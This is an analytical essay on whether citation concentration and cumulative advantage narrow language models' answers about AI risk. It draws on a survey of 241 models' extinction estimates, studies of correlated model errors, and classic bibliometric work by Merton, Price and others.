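# Cumulative advantage in sources and the narrowing of AI systems' reasoning about AI risk

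## What would it mean for an AI system's sources to narrow?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from vast amounts of human writing. Many people now ask them to explain public questions, including how dangerous artificial intelligence (AI) may become. A model's answer depends in part on whose writing it learned from. Attention in science is very uneven, partly because of cumulative advantage, in which past prominence itself causes further prominence. The sociologist Robert Merton called this the Matthew effect, and the historian of science Derek de Solla Price gave it a mathematical form. A similar process could in principle favour a few institutions' ways of describing AI risk, until models repeat those and little else.

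Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models a version of the question "How likely is AI to cause human extinction?" Their median answer was 10 percent. A model might in principle reason its way to such a figure, but it might also have picked it up from a survey of researchers, an essay about the survey, or another model's summary of the essay.

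### How a source reaches an answer

Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text from a very large collection. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, developers gather examples from across the internet, filter out harmful material, remove duplicates and try to improve the balance of topics. The model then works through billions or trillions of examples, and when it predicts wrongly, the training procedure adjusts the strengths of its internal connections. Suppose the collection holds five hundred passages in which a sentence about the probability of extinction ends in "10 percent", and five in which it ends in "nobody can put a number on this". The model will learn to treat the number as much more likely. It need not retain where any of the passages came from, so a survey can shape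 its answer without appearing in it. Removing duplicates helps only partly, because five hundred newspapers can each report the same survey in different words.

Post-training is later training that uses examples, ratings or written principles to shape how the model answers. If raters prefer an answer that gives a figure and mentions experts to one that declines to guess, the model will learn to give figures and mention experts, whatever the raters think of the experts' views. Such habits can also spread through distillation, in which developers train a "student" model on the outputs of a more powerful "teacher". The student may pick up a preference that its own developers never chose.

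Retrieval means fetching documents when a question is asked, so that the model can use them in its answer. In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) built a common version. They took the top 20 search results on a topic, picked out the paragraphs closest in meaning to the question, and gave the model up to 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) from them. In a system like this, a page's search engine rank matters a great deal, and a page from last week can count for more than ten years of earlier writing. Kauk's models had no web access, so retrieval can't have produced their 10 percent.

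The last route is the choice of references. A model that has to support its answer will cite papers or institutions, either from memory or from documents it has retrieved. It may choose them after the content of its answer is determined, in which case they affect what the reader looks up next but not the answer. A citation to a famous report is therefore weak evidence that the report produced the answer.

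### Framings of AI risk

A framing of AI risk is a way of saying what the danger is, what causes it, whom it harms and what people should do about it. This definition adapts Entman's *Framing* (1993), a widely used article in communication research. Entman defines framing as selecting some aspects of a subject and making them more noticeable, so that the text favours a particular account of the problem, its causes, its moral character and its remedy.

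In a loss-of-control framing, the danger is that very capable systems will pursue goals their makers did not intend and that nobody will be able to stop them. The harm would fall on all of humanity, and the remedies range from technical research to limits on development. A present-harms framing focuses on systems already in use, such as a hiring tool that marks down qualified women because it learned from past decisions that did the same, or a camera network that lets police track members of a minority across a city. These systems harm identifiable people, and the remedies are audits, bans and lawsuits.

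Other writers attribute AI risk to competition or concentrated power. In their accounts, rival firms or armies hand decisions to unsafe systems because they fear falling behind, or the owners of the strongest systems gather wealth and authority that nobody else can check. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts' judgements, lists the gathering of power and resources as a risk in its own right. For these problems, treaties and competition law look like natural remedies, but a technical fix to one model does not.

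A familiar term can also hide a choice of framing. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) observes that "loss of control" usually refers to takeover by capable, misaligned AI. It argues that this usage is too restrictive because disruption could make people lose control of things they depend on, such as a reliable food supply, without any AI gaining control of anything.

Framing can change people's choices even when the facts stay the same. Entman recounts an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky about a disease expected to kill 600 people. When the experimenters described a programme as saving 200 of them, 72 percent of participants chose it over a gamble. When they described the same programme as letting 400 die, 22 percent chose it. Omission can matter as much as framing. The extinction question covers only one problem, so a model could answer it carefully and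 still leave a reader unaware that a discriminatory hiring tool is also an AI risk.

Entman also shows how a frame can sustain itself. Before the Gulf War, American elites debated whether to fight at once or try sanctions first, and tacitly agreed not to argue for negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait. Journalists therefore did not treat negotiation as news, the idea won few supporters, and leaders felt no pressure to take it up. This looks very much like cumulative advantage, with a frame in place of a scientific paper.

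### Concentration, cumulative advantage and narrowing

Concentration, cumulative advantage and narrowing each need their own evidence. Sources are concentrated when a few of them hold a large share of citations, text or attention, whatever the cause. Cumulative advantage, in which well-known sources gain more attention because they are already well known, is a process that may have produced that concentration. Narrowing is a fall in the range of claims, arguments or framings that a set of answers contains. Evidence that everyone cites the same few institutes would show concentration, but it wouldn't establish that the institutes' fame brought them those citations or that the models' answers are getting narrower.

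Concentration can arise without cumulative advantage. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) offered 48 songs by unknown bands to 14,341 people on a website. Some participants saw only the names of bands and songs. The experimenters divided the rest among eight "worlds" and also showed them how often earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song. Downloads were unequal even among people who could not see anyone else's choices, because some songs had wider appeal. But downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds, and Salganik and colleagues could attribute the extra inequality to social influence because they had the first group for comparison. The same song could also do well in one world and poorly in another. Writing on AI risk has only one history and no comparison group, so an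 institute's lead in citations does not by itself show how much of that lead comes from earlier fame.

Cumulative advantage can also operate without producing much concentration. Suppose a hundred institutes start with a hundred citations each, and every new citation goes to an institute with probability proportional to its current count. This is cumulative advantage, because each citation an institute receives raises its chance of receiving the next. Yet however long the process runs, an institute's share will typically differ from its initial 1 percent by only about a tenth of a percentage point, because its early gains are small compared with the hundred citations it started with.

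Kozlowski, Andersen and Larivière (2023), in *Uncited articles and their effect on the concentration of citations*, accept that citations follow preferential attachment, another name for cumulative advantage. They still find that concentration fell by 5 to 8 percent between 1980 and 2020 when they counted uncited articles, mainly because far fewer articles went entirely uncited. Concentration stayed high throughout, so this is evidence that cumulative advantage can operate without increasing concentration, but not that it can operate without high concentration.

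Narrowing can happen without either. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) points out that a model cannot perfectly reproduce the range of ideas it trained on, because its data is finite and it has biases of its own. For example, a hundred equally prominent authors might each make one claim about AI risk that they all share and one that nobody else makes. A model that always gives the most likely answer would repeat the shared claim every time and lose the hundred rare ones, even though no author supplied more than 1 percent of the text. A model can also give fairly broad answers from a single source. The list of risks in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* includes unequal employment, environmental damage and power-seeking systems alongside concentrated power, so a model that drew only on that list would still cover a range of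 risks.

Whether AI systems' answers have narrowed depends on what they are compared with. Wright and colleagues tested 27 models on 155 topics and found that the diversity of claims in the models' answers had risen substantially over three years, but that every model's answers were still less diverse than a modest sample of ordinary web pages. The topics were mostly historical events and important figures in particular countries, so the result does not establish whether the same is true of answers about AI risk.

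Whether answers have narrowed also depends on the level of detail at which they are compared. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to extract the reasoning of guests on a technology podcast. On extinction, the opposing sides disagreed mainly about forecasts and about what causes what. The AI researcher Yann LeCun expects countermeasures to keep pace with AI threats, as spam filters have with spam. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy likens permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. A set of answers could include both men's conclusions but lose the premises that separate them, or it could settle on a single probability but offer many different reasons for it. Some premises are hard to count because speakers leave them unstated. Koçak and colleagues judged this to be true of 42.5 percent of the speakers' value premises.

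### Measuring the spread

Suppose that a model's answers about AI risk draw on four sources, with shares of 70, 10, 10 and 10 percent. The Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI) is the sum of the squared shares:

HHI = 0.7² + 0.1² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.52

Higher values mean more concentration. Four equal sources would give 0.25, and a single source would give 1.

Hill–Shannon diversity runs the other way, with higher values meaning more variety. It takes the entropy of the shares, a measure of how unpredictable the next item is, and turns it back into a count:

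D = exp(−Σ p ln p) = exp(−0.7 ln 0.7 − 3 × 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 2.6

The four sources are thus as diverse as about 2.6 equally common ones. Wright and colleagues apply the formula to claims. They break a model's answers into single claims, group the claims that mean the same thing, and compute D, the "effective number" of claims, from the groups' shares. A model with a D of 40 is in this sense twice as diverse as one with a D of 20. A sample of a given size may include nearly everything a repetitive model would say but miss many of a varied model's rarer claims, so Wright and colleagues cut their samples down until each covered about the same proportion of its model's full range of claims.

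The Gini coefficient is the expected difference in share between two randomly chosen sources, scaled so that 0 means equal shares and values near 1 mean one source has almost everything. The top-decile share is the portion that the most prominent tenth of sources hold.

| Sources | HHI | Hill–Shannon diversity | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four with 25 percent each | 0.25 | 4.0 | 0 |
| Four with 70, 10, 10 and 10 percent | 0.52 | 2.6 | 0.45 |
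| The same four, plus six that the model never uses | 0.52 | 2.6 | 0.78 |

In the bottom row, adding six unused sources leaves the answers, the HHI and the Hill–Shannon diversity unchanged but raises the Gini coefficient from 0.45 to 0.78. Kozlowski and colleagues ran into the same problem in real data. When they worked backwards from each year's reference lists and left out uncited articles, concentration rose by 4 to 7 percent instead of falling. Anyone who reports that a literature is becoming more concentrated has to state which neglected works the count includes.

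### The chain of claims

Prominence can narrow what AI systems say about AI risk, and keep narrowing it, only if four claims are true: writing on AI risk is concentrated; the selection of text and references favours sources that are already prominent; models absorb those sources' framings; and the models' outputs become part of the sources that later models use.

The claim about concentration would be wrong if no small group of institutions held a large share of the text, citations or attention. Given the trap above, a finding of no concentration should hold across different measures and when neglected works are included. It should also hold when counting by institution as well as by paper, since one institute can publish twenty modestly known papers.

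Favouritism in selection is harder to establish, because prominent sources may also be better or more relevant. The music experiment suggests hiding the signs of prominence and seeing what changes. If a model chose the same papers after someone removed or swapped the authors' names and citation counts, those signs would not be driving its choices. Similarly, if training filters and search engines kept obscure pages as readily as famous ones of similar quality on the same subject, they would not be favouring prominent sources.

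If a model describes a danger the way an institute does, that is only weak evidence that it absorbed the institute's framing. Both descriptions may simply be correct, or raters in post-training may have liked that sort of answer. The decisive test would be to train two otherwise identical models, one of them without the prominent texts, and compare their answers. If both used the same framings, that would refute the claim, at least for those texts. Kauk suggests a smaller version, which is to withhold published estimates of the risk from training and see whether the models still give the same figures.

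The chain would become a loop if the models' outputs returned as sources. Otherwise, prominent sources could still tilt the answers, but the tilt would not reinforce itself. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* describes how even a group of models can degenerate when they train on their collective output. The claim of a loop would be false for AI risk if model-written text on the subject stayed rare in later training collections and search results, or if it were common there but no more uniform than the human writing around it.

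## How alike are AI systems' answers about AI risk?

The most direct evidence is Kauk's survey of 241 models from 33 developers. In November 2026, Kauk asked each model for the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction" or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Each model also had to give a 90 percent confidence range, choose the main cause from a list of four, and explain its answer in at most 150 words. Kauk asked every model five times and averaged its answers.

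At their default settings, the middle 90 percent of models gave answers between 3.5 and 15.8 percent, with a median of 10. Kauk took the question word for word from the 2023 survey of AI researchers reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The middle 90 percent of the 1,321 researchers who answered it gave answers between 0 and 70 percent. The standard deviation of the researchers' answers, a measure of how far answers typically lie from the average, was 23.0 percentage points, five times the models' 4.6.

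The models' estimates are also becoming more alike. Their standard deviation was 5.5 points among models released before 5 March 2026, the median release date, and 3.4 points among those released since then. The typical estimate did not change with release date, but newer models' confidence ranges extended higher, allowing for more doubt about the best guess.

More expensive models, which are usually more capable, gave higher estimates. A typical model's estimate rose from 7.0 percent at $0.03 per million input tokens to 13.2 percent at $16. Models from Chinese developers gave somewhat higher estimates than American ones, roughly the difference between 10 and 12 percent, although a joint test of all regions was not significant at the usual threshold (P = 0.069). Longer reasoning barely changed the best guess, but the maximum setting raised the top of the range by 2.7 points compared with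 medium effort.

Agreement on the cause was even stronger. At default settings, 88 percent of answers named loss of control over AI ("rogue AI" in Kauk's list), 10 percent competitive pressure, about 1 percent failures inside organisations, and almost none malicious use.

### Is the comparison with researchers fair?

Each model's figure is the average of five answers, but each researcher answered once. Averaging removes some random variation, so it makes the models look more alike than single answers would. Kauk reports a reliability of 0.54 for a single answer, meaning that about 54 percent of the variance in single answers comes from lasting differences between models and the rest from chance. For five-answer averages the reliability is 0.85. These figures allow a rough correction:

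variance due to lasting differences ≈ 0.85 × 4.6² ≈ 18.0

variance of single answers ≈ 18.0 / 0.54 ≈ 33.3

standard deviation of single answers ≈ √33.3 ≈ 5.8

The correction is approximate because Kauk calculated reliability across all reasoning settings, not only the defaults. Even so, the researchers' answers remain about four times as spread out as the models'.

Chance variation doesn't explain much of the recent convergence either. Even if all the chance variation were in the older models' results, removing it would lower their standard deviation only from 5.5 points to about 4.9, still well above the newer models' 3.4.

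Comparing one model with one person may be misleading. A model learns from the writing of a great many people, so its answer may behave more like a group's average than an individual's opinion, and averages vary less. In the 2023 survey, separate groups of researchers answered three versions of the extinction question, with medians of 5, 10 and 5 percent. By that standard, the models' agreement is unremarkable. It still matters to anyone who consults them, because three chatbots would probably give much closer numbers than three researchers would.

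Averages also depend heavily on who is in the group, so there is no single human consensus to compare the models' answers with. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean answer of 50.5 percent when the audience of an event at Harvard was asked a slightly altered version of the question. These people had chosen to attend a talk on the subject. The researchers were self-selected too, since only 15 percent of those invited took part.

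Some of the researchers' disagreement may also come from uneven knowledge. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)* (2025) found that many AI experts had little exposure to the central concepts of AI safety. Large models have probably all been trained on text about those concepts. If so, the models agree more than the researchers partly because they share this information, which is less worrying than a loss of legitimate disagreement. Kauk's data cannot separate these two explanations.

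### What the question left out

All of these results depend on one English prompt, and its list of causes probably inflated the 88 percent. Kauk took the four causes from a 2023 overview of catastrophic AI risks by Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside. The categories overlap, since a race between companies may lead somebody to release a system that nobody can control, and that disaster could count as either "AI race" or "rogue AI". Kauk acknowledged in the prompt that causes interact but required a single choice. A model that assigned 40 percent of the blame to loss of control and 35 percent to competition would choose loss of control every time, so 241 such models would look unanimous.

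The outcome named in the question also tilts the answer, since "disempowerment of the human species" nearly describes lost control. Kauk shuffled the causes for every call, so the models weren't simply picking the first one. But the list had no "other" option and no separate entry for a few people gathering power through AI. Nobody asked the 1,321 researchers to choose from the list, so there is no human figure to compare with the 88 percent.

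People report a broader set of worries when asked broader questions. The 2023 survey also asked researchers how much concern eleven AI scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. The spread of false information ranked highest, with 86 percent calling it a substantial or extreme concern. The figure was 73 percent for authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations and 71 percent for worsening economic inequality. A model could name loss of control as the most likely cause of extinction and still rank these scenarios as the researchers did. A free-text question would have shown which dangers models raise unprompted, and whether they mean the same thing by losing control.

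Wording also affected the researchers' probabilities. When the extinction question gave "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" as the cause, the median answer was 10 percent. The median was 5 percent when the question asked about AI advances in general, even though that question seems to include the narrower one. Kauk tried only one wording, so the 3.5 to 15.8 percent range applies only to that prompt.

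Informal polls suggest that models' answers can diverge when the prompt changes. In Opper's *AI Roundtable Open Poll · 50 models*, on an AI vendor's website, a user told models to build their own mathematical model of catastrophic risk and ignore everyone else's estimates. The median of 49 answers was 21 percent, but GPT-5.5 pro gave about 1 percent and DeepSeek V3.2 gave 64 percent. This is weak evidence, and the medians are not comparable because the prompt covered a wider class of disasters than Kauk's. Still, such widely spread answers are hard to reconcile with a stable estimate near 10 percent.

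Asking for an independent estimate produced more varied numbers, but the reasoning behind them was much the same. Qwen3.7 Plus, o4 Mini and GLM 5 all multiplied the chances that somebody builds human-level AI, that its goals turn out wrong and that catastrophe follows. The inputs don't look carefully calculated. Hermes 4 405B, Grok 4 and MiMo V2.5 Pro all put the chance of such AI at 65 percent, but by 2040, 2050 and 2100 respectively. Grok 4 multiplied its factors and got 7.8 percent, then reported 12 percent after adding a vague allowance for rare events.

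There is little evidence about models' other opinions on AI. Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, found that models recommend AI prominently when people ask what to study or where to invest. Changing only a job's title to an AI-related one raised models' salary predictions by about 10 percent. A model can evidently give a 10 percent chance of extinction and also promote careers in AI. The evidence on regulation is mostly anecdotal. IBTimes UK reported that ChatGPT declined to sign a statement on superintelligence, calling it overbroad, while Gemini laid out the arguments for and against signing. Two chatbots are too few to establish much, but models that agree on the probability of extinction may well disagree about policy.

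### Why might the models agree?

Kauk thinks the answers probably reflect human writing, including published polls. Many published figures are near 10 percent. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists estimates of 10 to 20 percent from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, 10 to 25 percent from Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and about 20 percent from Elon Musk. Hinton told CNN that anyone who gives such a number is making a wild guess. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey of experts from May and June 2026. Their median estimate of the chance that an AI catastrophe kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 was 10 percent if AI progresses rapidly and 2 percent if it progresses slowly.

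However, the researchers' median answer to Kauk's exact question was 5 percent, half the models' figure, so the models did not simply repeat the survey's headline answer. Writers often summarise the survey differently, which may explain the gap. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)*, for example, reports that roughly 40 percent of respondents gave more than a 10 percent chance of catastrophe. If a model's training data included many such summaries, the number 10 would appear there more often than the median of 5. This is a guess, but somebody could test it by counting the figures in a training collection.

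Only 18 percent of the models' explanations contained a word such as "survey", "expert" or "forecaster". This is weak evidence about how much the models relied on surveys or experts, because the count would include an explanation that mentioned experts only to disagree with them and miss one that used an argument about misaligned goals to justify a number taken from a survey. Kauk also did not analyse the models' reasoning before they answered, which may have contained more of these references.

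Similar post-training could also produce the agreement. If developers reward answers that sound serious but measured, models will avoid both 0 and 50 percent, and 10 percent is a convenient figure in between. In Opper's *AI Roundtable Debate · 6 models*, one model defended 10 percent on almost exactly these grounds of tone, writing that it "captures the severe gravity of the existential threat without slipping into unsupported fatalism". In the same debate, Kimi K2.5 dropped from 25 percent to 10, partly because other models had appealed to expert surveys. In Opper's *AI Roundtable Poll · 5 models*, which offered bands of probability, Kimi K2.5 had been one of three models that chose 26 to 50 percent. These exchanges are only illustrations, but they suggest that published surveys and a preference for moderate answers can work together.

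A third explanation is that models have knowledge of what systems like them can do. Kauk cites experiments in which models could partly predict which questions they would answer correctly, and notes that the higher estimates from expensive models would fit this account. Other results in the survey fit it poorly. Models released in late 2026 are far more capable than those of 2024, yet release date had no clear association with the estimate. Longer reasoning ought to help a model use any self-knowledge, but it left the best guess almost unchanged. The risk also depends on systems that don't exist yet and on what companies and governments do with them, which a model could not learn by examining itself. Self-knowledge might contribute slightly, but it is a poor explanation for why so many different models give the same number.

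### What is the agreement worth as evidence?

If 241 independent judges had all arrived at about 10 percent, that would be impressive. But as Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed, a set of dependent sources carries only as much information as some smaller number of independent ones. In the simplest case, n judges are equally accurate and the errors of every pair correlate at r. The average of their answers is then as accurate as the average of

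n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent judges. Averaging cancels the errors that differ from judge to judge, but it can't touch an error that they all share. With 241 models and an assumed r of 0.5, the effective number is 241 / 121, or about two. Adding models hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/r.

| Correlation between errors (r) | Effective number, 9 models | Effective number, 241 models |
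|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 241 |
| 0.1 | 5.0 | 9.6 |
| 0.25 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| 0.39 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 0.77 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

Researchers have measured r only on questions whose answers they could check. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. An answer counted as an error if it differed from the majority answer of 100 human annotators. The mean correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. Their unanimous answers were right 90.9 percent of the time, whereas those of nine equally accurate independent voters would almost always be right.

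Other studies found similar dependence, and it seems to get worse as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models' answers to four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time, compared with one third for random guessing. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026) found that models that erred chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 percent, below the best single model's 90.5. These agreement rates are not correlations, so they can't be used in the formula, but they show how a large majority of models can be confidently wrong.

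Choosing models from different developers reduces shared errors only modestly. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, trained simple classifiers to read true-or-false judgements from 15 models' internal activity. Errors correlated at 0.36 within a family of models and 0.26 across families. Two models from different families both accepted 8.9 percent of false claims, compared with 9.8 percent for two from the same family. Most of the difference between pairs came from how accurate the models were.

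Forecasting is closer to Kauk's question. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) had three models forecast 568 events that had already been decided, and found a mean error correlation of 0.77. Spiro defined the error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Every forecaster's error therefore includes the same outcome, so errors can correlate even when forecasts differ. If one forecaster always says 40 percent and another always says 60, they disagree on every question, but their errors correlate perfectly. Spiro compares the 0.77 with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but the comparison exaggerates the difference unless the human figures were calculated the same way.

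Spiro also found that all three models overestimated how often events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. A similar bias about extinction could account for much of a 10 percent estimate of its probability. Nobody has shown that the bias extends to such a remote event, but agreement between models would conceal a shared error of this kind.

Adding an unusual model to a combined forecast can improve it more than adding another good one. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, combined five models' forecasts on 113 questions. Most of the leading models made nearly the same predictions, so removing GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro from the best combination reduced its accuracy by almost nothing. Removing Grok 4 reduced accuracy the most, although it ranked only third on its own, because its forecasts differed from the rest. If this holds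 for AI risk, we would learn more from a few models with distinctive training than from another two hundred versions of the usual ones.

If r is between 0.25 and 0.77, Kauk's 241 models are equivalent to between little more than one and four independent judges. The r for questions about extinction could lie outside that range. It may well be higher than for sentence pairs or legal questions, because models have no extinction outcomes to learn from and must rely more on what people have written.

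Researchers can't estimate r from the narrow spread alone. Each model's error combines an error shared by all the models with one of its own, and r is the shared error's fraction of the total variance. The spread in Kauk's survey reflects only the models' own errors. Similarly, a few hundred thermometers that one factory had set three degrees too high would agree as closely as accurate ones. If r is 0.5, the shared error is typically as large as the differences between models, about 4.6 points, and if r is 0.9, it is three times as large, about 14 points. Either value is compatible with the same 241 answers, because the shared error shifts them all equally. If the errors were independent, the models' average would be accurate to about 0.3 points. To find out how much less accurate it is, researchers would need to ask the same models many related questions whose answers can be checked, such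 as forecasts about AI progress that have since come due.

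## How does early prominence turn into more citations?

Models that learn from the same writing can share its errors, so it matters how some writing becomes much better known than the rest. Sociologists have long studied this in science. *The Matthew Effect in Science* (Merton, 1968) drew on Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with Nobel laureates, who repeatedly told her that famous scientists get too much credit and unknown ones too little. This happened mostly when a famous scientist published with an unknown one, or when two scientists of unequal standing independently made the same discovery.

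Merton thought that fame also affects what scientists read. A chemist read only about half a percent of the articles in chemistry journals, so chemists needed a quick way to choose, and an author's name gave them one. In an American Psychological Association study, the author's identity accounted for 15 to 23 percent of psychologists' choices of articles. Merton said such choices can confirm themselves, because readers who expect a famous scientist's paper to be important read it with special care, get more out of it, and conclude that they were right. Conversely, when the physicist Lord Rayleigh's name went missing from a manuscript, a committee of the British Association turned the paper down, then found merit in it after learning who had written it.

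Merton did not think all of this was harmful, since nobody can read a whole literature and a well-known name can help a good idea spread quickly. But his evidence was mostly testimony and anecdotes, and he admitted that almost nothing was known about how often editors and referees favoured famous authors. He also reported that physicists with more prestigious awards were better known to their colleagues, but we would expect that if they had simply done better work.

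### Price's rule

Price (1976), in *A General Theory of Bibliometric and Other Cumulative Advantage Processes*, proposed a simple rule for this process. A paper's chance of receiving the next citation is proportional to the number it already has, c, plus a constant, k:

chance of the next citation ∝ c + k

Without the constant k, an uncited paper could never get its first citation. Price provisionally set k at 1, which amounts to counting publication itself as a citation. A paper with nine citations is then ten times as likely as an uncited one to receive the next citation.

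As new papers keep arriving and old ones keep gaining citations, the proportions settle into a stable and very lopsided pattern. If there is one citation per paper on average, the fraction of papers with exactly c citations is

4 / ((c + 1)(c + 2)(c + 3))

Two thirds of papers have no citations, and about one in 231 has at least 20. If every new citation went to a paper chosen at random, only about one in a million would have that many.

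For large c, the fraction falls roughly as 1/c³. Price compared this with a count of nearly 1.9 million papers in the 1967 citation index and found an exponent of 3.2, close to the 3 that his theory predicted. The fit was worse for papers with few citations. The formula implies that half of all cited papers have exactly one citation, but in the index 73 percent did. Price had warned that the formula's predictions for low counts depend on the choice of constant, and he did not use them as evidence for his theory.

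The role of luck is easiest to see with two papers. Suppose they are equally good and start with one citation each, and that each later citation goes to one of them with probability proportional to its current count. Each paper has a 1/2 chance of getting the first later citation. Whichever gets it then has two of the three citations, so it gets the next with probability 2/3. Paper A therefore gets both with probability 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. So does paper B, which leaves a probability of 1/3 that they get one each. In general, after n later citations, every possible split has probability 1/(n + 1).

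In the long run, then, paper A's share is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. Half the time it is below one quarter or above three quarters, which means that one of two equally good papers gets at least three quarters of the citations by chance alone. If 100 citations were divided between the papers by independent coin tosses, a split at least that lopsided would occur less than once in a million tries.

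As with the hundred institutes that each started with a hundred citations, luck matters much less if both papers already have several.

| Citations each paper starts with | Chance that one paper ends with at least three quarters |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50 percent |
| 2 | 31 percent |
| 5 | 10 percent |
| 10 | 2 percent |

We can't tell from the citation record alone whether luck was responsible. Suppose earlier citations have no influence, and paper A instead has a fixed probability of winning each citation, set by the difference in quality between the two papers. If this probability is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across many such pairs, each possible citation record occurs exactly as often as it would under the luck explanation. Telling the two explanations apart requires either an independent measure of quality or a way to rerun history. If quality is responsible, the same paper should win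 in every rerun.

### Copied references and hardened claims

Price did not explain why citations should attract more citations. One possibility is that authors copy references from one another. In *Read before you cite!*, Simkin and Roychowdhury looked for evidence of this in misprinted references. A famous physics paper had about 4,300 citations, and 196 of them had an error in the volume, page or year. Only 45 of these errors were distinct, and one wrong page number appeared 78 times. People seldom make the same typing mistake independently, so most of the 196 citers had probably copied someone else's reference. Dividing 45 by 196 gives a rough estimate that 23 percent of citers had consulted the original.

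In *Theory of citing*, Simkin and Roychowdhury (2011) extended the method to twelve well-known papers and concluded that authors copy 70 to 90 percent of citations. That conclusion is probably too confident. Someone can read a paper and still copy its details from another reference list. Some authors repeated their own earlier mistakes, and allowing for them raises the 23 percent figure to 29 percent. The citation database also introduced errors. Of 88 apparent misprints that Simkin and Roychowdhury checked, 16 were correct in the original articles. Still, none of this comes close to explaining 78 copies of one wrong page number.

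Copying is enough to produce Price's rule. Suppose an author picks m papers at random from a literature of N, cites them, and copies each of their references with probability p. The author can find a paper with c citations directly, with probability m/N. The author can also find it through any of the c papers that cite it, and each of these adds mp/N. The expected number of new citations is

(m/N)(1 + pc)

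which is proportional to c + 1/p. This is Price's rule with a constant of 1/p. Simkin and Roychowdhury set m to 5 and p to 0.14, so a paper with seven citations is about twice as likely to gain another as an uncited one. Their model predicts that one paper in 420 will pass 500 citations, or 44 of the roughly 18,500 papers in their physics data. The actual number was 44. The match is less impressive than it sounds because they chose m and p to fit the same data. But it does show that a literature can have "renowned" papers even if nobody who cites them judges their quality.

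Copying spreads a reference, but chains of citations can also change how certain a claim appears. Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, traced the claim that muscle in patients with a rare muscle disease produces β amyloid, a protein known from Alzheimer's disease, and that the protein injures the muscle. He found 242 papers that discussed the claim and 675 citations among them. Ten papers contained most of the relevant experimental evidence. Four supported the claim and six weakened or refuted it, but the four supporting papers received 94 percent of the 214 citations to the ten.

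Greenberg counted every path of supporting citations from one paper's claim back to another's, and 95 percent of the paths passed through four reviews by one research group. The reviews added no data. Some later papers also stated claims with more certainty than the papers they cited. One paper had suggested that deposits of the protein "may represent early changes" in the disease, and a later paper cited it when stating as fact that the deposits come first. When Greenberg simulated a network in which every supportive statement also acknowledged the contrary evidence, five of the six neglected papers became authorities.

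The authors' standing cannot explain why the four supportive papers were cited and the six others neglected, because all four supportive papers and two of the neglected ones came from the same laboratory. Readers of that laboratory's work cited the papers that supported the claim and passed over those that didn't. Greenberg studied only one claim, which he chose partly because of its importance to patients, so his network shows how a weak claim can come to be accepted as fact, but not how often this happens.

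### Separating advantage from merit

Salganik and colleagues' music experiment comes close to rerunning history, because every song started with no downloads in each of the eight "worlds". The researchers measured a song's quality by its popularity in the comparison group. Better songs did better on average. The best songs never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible.

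The researchers ran the experiment twice, first showing each participant the songs in a random arrangement with their download counts, then ranking the songs by downloads. In the second run, success was more unequal and varied more between worlds. A popularity ranking therefore seems to have a stronger effect than the counts alone, though the participants also differed, with 36 percent female in the first run and 74 percent in the second.

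*Leading the Herd Astray* reports a later experiment with 12,207 participants, in which the researchers inverted the songs' popularity rankings so that unpopular songs appeared to be hits. For most songs the false popularity became real over time, which merit cannot explain, but the very best songs eventually recovered. Both experiments involved free music and mostly young listeners. Scientists have more reason to look closely before they choose what to cite, although the misprints suggest that they often don't.

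A prize can change a scientist's status without changing papers already in print. *Matthew* (Azoulay, Stuart and Wang, 2012) uses this to study scientists appointed as investigators at the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a prestigious position that also brings resources. It counts later citations only to papers published before the appointment, so the new resources could not have improved them. It pairs each paper with another from the same journal and time that had gathered citations at the same rate. The paired papers were by scientists who had won other early-career awards but not this one.

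According to MIT News, the final version of the study compared 3,636 such pairs and found that the appointment raised citations by 12 percent. The effect was nearly twice as large for papers in lower-profile journals, while papers in *Cell*, *Nature* or *Science* gained little, presumably because readers already had reason to trust them. The effect was also larger in new areas of research and for scientists who had been less well known. Status apparently matters most when readers are unsure how good the work is.

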